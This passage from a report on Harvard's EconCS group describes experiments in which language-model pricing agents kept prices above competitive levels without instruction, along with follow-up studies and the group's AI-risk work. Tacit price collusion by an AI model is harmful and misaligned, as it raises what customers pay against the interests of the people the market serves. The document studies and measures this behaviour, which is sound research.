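When the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more, models with either set of instructions answered yes 20 times out of 20. The instructions therefore seem to have changed what the models took into account, rather than whether they could identify this effect.

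A smaller experiment tested the same thing in an auction where two bidders value an item equally and the winner pays its own bid. Competition should push both bids to the full value. Models reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often made 0.6%.

### Rewinding the market

The researchers could not tell from high prices alone why the models avoided undercutting. Some of the models' written plans mentioned the danger of a price war, which was a clue, but a language model's explanation of its behaviour may not be the real cause. An inquiry into human managers would probably have to stop there, but the researchers could go back to an earlier point, change one thing and run the models again, as a programmer does with a faulty program. They call this method implantation, and it is a good example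 of what computer science can offer economics.

They first split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. A measure of similarity in meaning placed 221 of them closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. From these they chose three typical sentences, including a warning against price drops that could set off a price war.

They then went back to the point just before one of periods 2 to 13 in each of the 42 original runs. They replaced one model's plans with one of the three sentences, erased its insights in case they contradicted the new plan, and had it set a price. Doing this for both models, all twelve periods and all three sentences gave 42 × 2 × 12 × 3 = 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

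The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. The increase was 0.058 for models with the second set of instructions and 0.020 for those with the first, which fits the idea that the first group already tended to avoid price wars.

A second test makes it unlikely that erasing the insights explains the whole price increase by itself. When the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting and erased the insights in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the plan does affect the price. But the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of price wars can only be part of the explanation.

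Retaliation was also mild. Under the first set of instructions, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was lower by about 0.01 on average. Under the second, the response was about a fifth of that. Undercutting might therefore have been profitable. The averages could hide a few strong responses, but the models seem to have set prices more to avoid a price war than to punish price cuts.

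Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, to mean high prices that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to. American law defines it more narrowly. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) quoted Judge Richard Posner's observation that the Sherman Act doesn't require sellers to compete and only forbids them from agreeing not to. Nobody in the experiment made such an agreement. In 2024, ChatGPT would firmly refuse to help a shopkeeper form a cartel, but the shopkeeper could have used the same model in good faith to set prices and still ended up with high ones.

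### Do the results hold in messier markets?

The 2024 results came from GPT-4, which is now an old model. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. Profits were still above the competitive level with the more capable model, but less than halfway from there to the monopoly level.

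In simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann, two language-model sellers also kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* (2026). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reuses the Harvard market and its prompts to study different models and a different number of firms.

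The main objection is that the two sellers are too alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues ran a similar market with models based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied the sellers one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
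| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The reasons are mostly familiar from economics. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to a future price war, and a seller that can't see its competitor's prices clearly can't punish a price cut. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

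Fish and colleagues had tested some variations themselves. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated, when one firm had a better product, and when the two firms used different instructions. When both models were told that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The models were still told to seek profits over many periods, which may explain why this result differs from the finding about short-sighted sellers. Their plans also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the new instruction had drawn their attention to the future.

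The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the outcome in practice depends on how similar real sellers are. Competing shops may well buy the same pricing software and give it similar instructions. Keppo and colleagues cite field evidence that pricing algorithms raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted one. Even their mixed pairs of language models charged 7% to 21% more than they would have under competition.

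### Testing models as economic agents

The same researchers have since built a more general set of tests, *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), which separates what a model can do from what it tends to choose. In one test of ability, a model must assign workers to tasks without knowing anyone's preferences. It has up to 100 attempts, and after each one it receives a few worker-task pairs that would suit each other better than their current matches. With 50 workers, GPT-4o scored 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 90.5.

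The litmus tests, which measure tendency, have no correct answer. In one, a model assigns work for a company and has to balance revenue against equal pay, where full equality costs about 30% of revenue. A score of 0 means the model chose equality and 1 means it chose revenue. In the February 2026 version, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.01 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. Two other scores help readers judge whether this result is meaningful. They measure whether the model can pursue either goal when told to and whether it chooses consistently. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent but inconsistent, with every run scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8.

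A third litmus test adapts the pricing market. The researchers ran it only on a small scale because long experiments with several models are expensive. In those runs, models from Anthropic and Google, as well as OpenAI, set high prices to varying degrees.

They also checked whether small changes in wording alter a model's choices. Adding a user's name to a question about taking money now or later made almost no difference across 36 names. That is reassuring, but a name is irrelevant to the question, whereas the two sets of pricing instructions suggested different strategies. GPT-5.2 played the pricing game only with the first set, so it is unclear whether a sentence about undercutting would still lower its prices.

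## The seminar, the students and the group's place in Harvard computer science

The EconCS group's doctoral students organise its research seminar, which meets on Friday afternoons during term. Sadie Zhao and Jakob de Raaij organised it in autumn 2025. The first meeting of that term had no speaker and was for introductions, to help newcomers (Zhao and de Raaij, 2025, *Fall 2025 EconCS Seminars*). The later meetings were one-hour talks, some by visitors and some by members presenting their own work.

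The seminar has moved with the computer scientists. In spring 2015 it met mostly in Maxwell Dworkin, the computer science building on the Cambridge campus, according to the Harvard EconCS Group's *Seminar Schedule Spring 2015* (2015). The schedule describes the seminar as something the group does every semester, so it was probably well established by then. Meetings lasted an hour and three-quarters. Two of the ten had two speakers, and another two took place in the Littauer Center, which houses the economics department.

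The seminar still met in Maxwell Dworkin in spring 2017 and had moved to Pierce Hall by autumn 2018. By October 2024 it met in Harvard's Science and Engineering Complex, across the river in Allston. Parkes had spent six years co-chairing the committee on the engineering school's future in Allston.

### From crowd work to language models

Several talks in 2015 were about online platforms. Two covered how to pay crowd workers, who do small tasks over the internet, so that they do them well. Another was about bias in Airbnb reviews, and another was about selling online advertisements.

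The Harvard EconCS Group's *Seminar Schedule Fall 2018* (2018) lists nine talks. Platforms are still prominent, and no title mentions a language model. Two Uber employees spoke about pricing and matching, and Munther Dahleh of MIT proposed a marketplace for data. Sven Seuken, a former student of Parkes, spoke on iterative combinatorial auctions that use machine learning, a newer approach to the problem of Parkes's thesis. Five of the ten speakers were current or former members of the group or, in Gonczarowski's case, later joined the Harvard faculty.

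By autumn 2025 the mix had changed, and two of the five talks in the Harvard EconCS Group's *Past EconCS Seminars* and related listings were about language models. Tina Eliassi-Rad of Northeastern University examined what people mean when they claim that a language model "knows" something. Liu (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had no established guidelines for running economic experiments on these models, and suggested some. The lack of guidelines is a practical concern for anyone in the group who runs such experiments, given how much a sentence or two of instructions changed the prices in the collusion study.

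In a third talk, Ruru Hoong of Harvard discussed people who make decisions with advice from AI. Their biases can stop good advice from improving the outcome. Hoong proposed "calibrated coarsening", which means giving the person a less detailed version of the AI's prediction.

The other two talks would have fitted the older programmes fairly well. Nikhil Garg discussed recommendation systems that help people find jobs, schools and partners. Gerdus Benade discussed a food rescue platform that gives each donation to the first charity to claim it, which favours whoever answers fastest. He called his aim "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. Procaccia's lottery for citizens' panels follows much the same principle, because it raises the lowest chance of selection first.

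Five talks are only about a third of the 14 entries for that term, so the proportion is rough, but the timing is a little clearer. Of eight talks between October and December 2024, one was about how people form expectations of AI, and the rest were on subjects such as fair division, persuasion and contracts. In February 2025 a visiting doctoral student spoke on language models as risk scorers. The absence of language models in 2018 is weak evidence of the group's taste, because hardly any economists were studying them then. By 2025 the field as a whole had changed, and the seminar had changed with it.

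In June 2026, the Harvard EconCS Group's *EconCS Seminars* page still gave the details for autumn 2025. The organisers keep the current schedule on a calendar that the group shares with other universities.

### The Boston hub

The shared calendar belongs to the Boston Economics and Computation Hub, or BEACH, which also runs a mailing list and a directory of researchers. According to Boston University's *BEACH Days* (2025), the hub aims in part to bring together people in the area who work on economics and computing, whatever their discipline or institution. It plans one workshop day a semester. The first, held at Boston University on 4 April 2025, was on behavioural models, which describe how people actually make decisions rather than how a perfectly rational person would.

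Kira Goldner and Divyarthi Mohan organised that day and the next one, on 18 November 2025. The second was about predictions and how to reward people for making good ones, a topic close to Chen's work on prediction markets. On both days, hour-long introductory talks alternated with half-hour talks on recent research, so a first-year student could follow the research talks.

Researchers in the area had cooperated in this way before. Parkes helped organise a Cambridge Area Economics and Computation Day in November 2011, and a second followed in April 2013. The 2015 seminar schedule linked to a calendar of other talks around Boston. The hub gives the area a regular series of workshops and one place for announcements.

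### Where the students and postdocs went

The older EconCS Group people page lists 32 former doctoral students and 20 former postdocs. It seems to date from the second half of 2020, because it includes a postdoc who arrived in March of that year and lists another, who left in August, as former. Parkes advised 27 of the doctoral students, some jointly with other professors, and Chen advised the other five: Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Michael Ruberry, Bo Waggoner and Ming Yin.

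The page gives most people's first jobs:

| First job | Former doctoral students | Former postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 5 | 15 |
| Another postdoctoral post | 15 | 0 |
| Company or other employer | 8 | 3 |
| Something else, or no job listed | 4 | 2 |

The postdocs did well on the academic job market. Fei Fang went to Carnegie Mellon, Nisarg Shah to Toronto, Lirong Xia to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who wrote with Chen on prediction markets and learning, to the University of California, Los Angeles. Procaccia appears on the page's lists of both postdocs and faculty.

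More doctoral students became professors than their first jobs suggest. The table lists James Zou and Haoqi Zhang as postdocs, but Zou later took a post at Stanford and Zhang took one at Northwestern. Katy Milkman went straight to the Wharton School, and Seuken to the University of Zurich. Lahaie joined Yahoo! Research, and Juda joined Google.

The page isn't a complete record. Eric Balkanski ran the seminar in 2016–17 and defended his thesis at Harvard in 2019, yet he is not among the 32. The numbers have also grown. Parkes's résumé of September 2026 lists 33 past and present postdocs and 42 past doctoral students, including Kehang Zhu, who was due to finish that November, and Hugh Zhang, who left for Scale AI without a degree. Chen's total must also be higher, since at least two of her students on the older page, Juntao Wang and Chara Podimata, reached the thesis-committee stage in 2022.

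Recent graduates have gone on to a similar range of jobs. Of the six on Parkes's list with end dates between November 2025 and November 2026, Tonghan Wang became an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, two took postdoctoral posts at business schools, and the other three went to Google, Spotify and the start-up Exa AI. Three of the six had Chen, Tambe or Gonczarowski as a second adviser. In the early years, Parkes's co-advisers mostly came from outside the group, so its professors now seem to share students more than they once did.

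Some of these careers began with undergraduate research. Yanchen Jiang wrote an undergraduate thesis with Parkes on how to sell information, stayed for a doctorate, and worked on GemNet, the network that designs auctions, before leaving for Google's market algorithms team in 2026. William Chen's undergraduate thesis on ranking data, *How to Order Sushi*, led to a paper at a major machine learning conference. David Huang's 2024 undergraduate thesis was on using language models as stand-ins for bidders in combinatorial auctions. Parkes had proposed software agents for bidders in 2001, but those agents could not hold a conversation.

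### A group without a department

Economics and computation at Harvard is a research area within computer science, which is one of the subject areas of SEAS. Doctoral students take their degrees in computer science or whichever other subject admitted them. Ten of the 42 students on Parkes's list were in other programmes, including statistics, applied mathematics and physics, and one of the ten was at MIT.

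The group overlaps with neighbouring groups. The Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS), which Tambe directs, has a wider remit than EconCS but has been especially useful to it for hiring postdocs. Thirteen of Parkes's 33 postdocs held CRCS fellowships, among them Procaccia, Fang, Shah and Xia.

The group also overlaps with theoretical computer science. Christopher Thorpe, who finished in 2008, had Parkes and Michael Rabin as advisers. Rabin was a theorist and cryptographer who had shared the Turing Award. Thorpe worked on auctions in which the auctioneer can prove that the result is right without revealing the bids.

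The airport example shows why a bidder might want such a proof. Bidder 2 pays 4 because bidder 1 offered 10 for the pair of slots. A dishonest auctioneer could claim that bidder 1 offered 12. Bidders 2 and 3 would still win, since their bids add up to 13, but their payments would rise from 4 and 3 to 12 − 6 = 6 and 12 − 7 = 5. The auctioneer would collect 11 instead of 7, and neither winner could tell. Publishing all the bids would expose the lie, but it would also show everyone what each airline thinks a slot is worth. Bidders can instead commit to their bids in encrypted form, and the auctioneer can then prove that the payments follow from those bids without revealing them. Parkes, Rabin, Thorpe and Stuart Shieber, another Harvard computer scientist, hold a patent on a method of this kind.

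The Harvard EconCS Group now describes its subject as AI and algorithms "for social and economic impact", and says it has expanded beyond economics to fields such as political science and public health. This fairly describes Procaccia's and Tambe's work, but it also makes the group's boundaries harder to define, because a good deal of computer science could fit it too.

Enrolment in the undergraduate course CS 136, "Economics and Computation", suggests that the subject has reached beyond specialists. Parkes started the course in autumn 2011 with 10 students. Enrolment was around 50 in the middle of the decade, then rose to 95 in autumn 2019 and 109 in autumn 2021, before falling to 83 in autumn 2023. The eleven terms he lists total 641 enrolments. His graduate course on the same subject had never drawn more than 32 students in a term.

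Enrolment is only a rough measure, though, because interest in computing grew at many universities in those years and a popular lecturer attracts students whatever the subject. The fall in 2023 is a single observation, so it doesn't show much. The course was large for an optional one that joins two disciplines. At its peak, it had about half as many students as a machine learning course that Parkes co-taught, which had 217.

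### Parkes as dean

Parkes was area dean for computer science, the equivalent of a department chair, from July 2013 to June 2017. From March 2017 he co-directed the Harvard Data Science Initiative, which supports work with data across the university, and from that September he also co-directed a business analytics programme. He gave up both roles in October 2023, when he became dean of SEAS.

As dean, Parkes has influence that ordinary professors don't. He chairs the school's steering committee and sits on the committee on appointments and promotions of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which includes SEAS. In principle this should help the EconCS group get new posts or more space, though it is hard to find a case where it has. Chen, Procaccia and Tambe all arrived before he became dean. The only grant on his list that began afterwards, $853,000 from the National Science Foundation, is for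 a regional programme that helps researchers commercialise their work. A dean from a small field may also feel obliged not to favour it.

Parkes last taught CS 136 in the term he became dean and has listed no regular course since. His two remaining doctoral students are in their fifth and seventh years, and each has another adviser at MIT. His one current postdoc also has a primary mentor at MIT. He appears to have taken on no new doctoral student since about 2022, the year he went to work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That was before he became dean, so the deanship can't be the only reason.

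Parkes still does research. A paper he co-wrote on getting AI systems to coordinate with people earned a spotlight talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, and he supervised an undergraduate thesis completed in May 2026. But the other professors presumably now do most of the recruiting and day-to-day supervision of doctoral students. If Parkes returns to full-time research after his term as dean, he will largely have to build a new team.

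### The group and AI risk

Parkes has been discussing long-term AI risk for longer than most academics. In February 2009 he sat on a panel about the long-term future of AI that the main American AI society convened at Asilomar in California. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico on AI's opportunities and challenges. That August he began a three-year project, "Mechanism Design for Multiple AIs", with $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. From 2023 to 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, gave him $140,000 for work on making such systems robust.

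He and Shah, the former postdoc, also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which has 44 authors, with Lewis Hammond as the first. The paper starts from the observation that a group of AI systems can do harm even if each one behaves acceptably when tested alone. It distinguishes three ways this can happen: systems with the same goals may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may end up in conflict, and systems that ought to compete may collude. The pricing experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer is an example of collusion.

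Another piece of Harvard work in this area has a thinner connection to the group. Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student in computer science, asked how a government could check that nobody was breaking agreed rules about training large AI models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a scheme with three parts:

- Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training.
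- The developer would keep records that could show an inspector what training had produced that snapshot.
- Governments would track the sale of chips, so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock.

The inspector is a little like a bidder who wants proof of an honest price, because the developer has to show that it followed the rules without giving everyone its model and data. The scheme depends on technical steps that nobody had fully worked out, and it fails if enough chips go uncounted. Parkes sat on Shavit's thesis committee in October 2023 but was not the adviser, so this is better described as work from the same computer science community than as the EconCS group's own.

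This work is a small part of what the group does. The two AI-risk grants total $340,000, or 1.5% of the about $22.1 million in grants that Parkes lists. The share rises to only 2.5% without the largest grant, $8.75 million from Amazon's cloud computing business for a project at the Data Science Initiative. These figures exclude the other professors' own grants. None of the dissertation titles Parkes lists mentions AI safety or AI risk.

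Counting by label probably gives too low a figure, because the group has always studied how self-interested parties interact under a set of rules, and those parties are now often AI systems. In 2019 a US defence research agency began funding Parkes's work on mechanism design for "multi-actor worlds" with almost $2 million, nearly six times the combined value of the two AI-risk grants. Eric Mibuari's 2024 dissertation was partly about how to reduce collusion between algorithms. After another year at Harvard as a postdoc, Mibuari became an AI safety research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.
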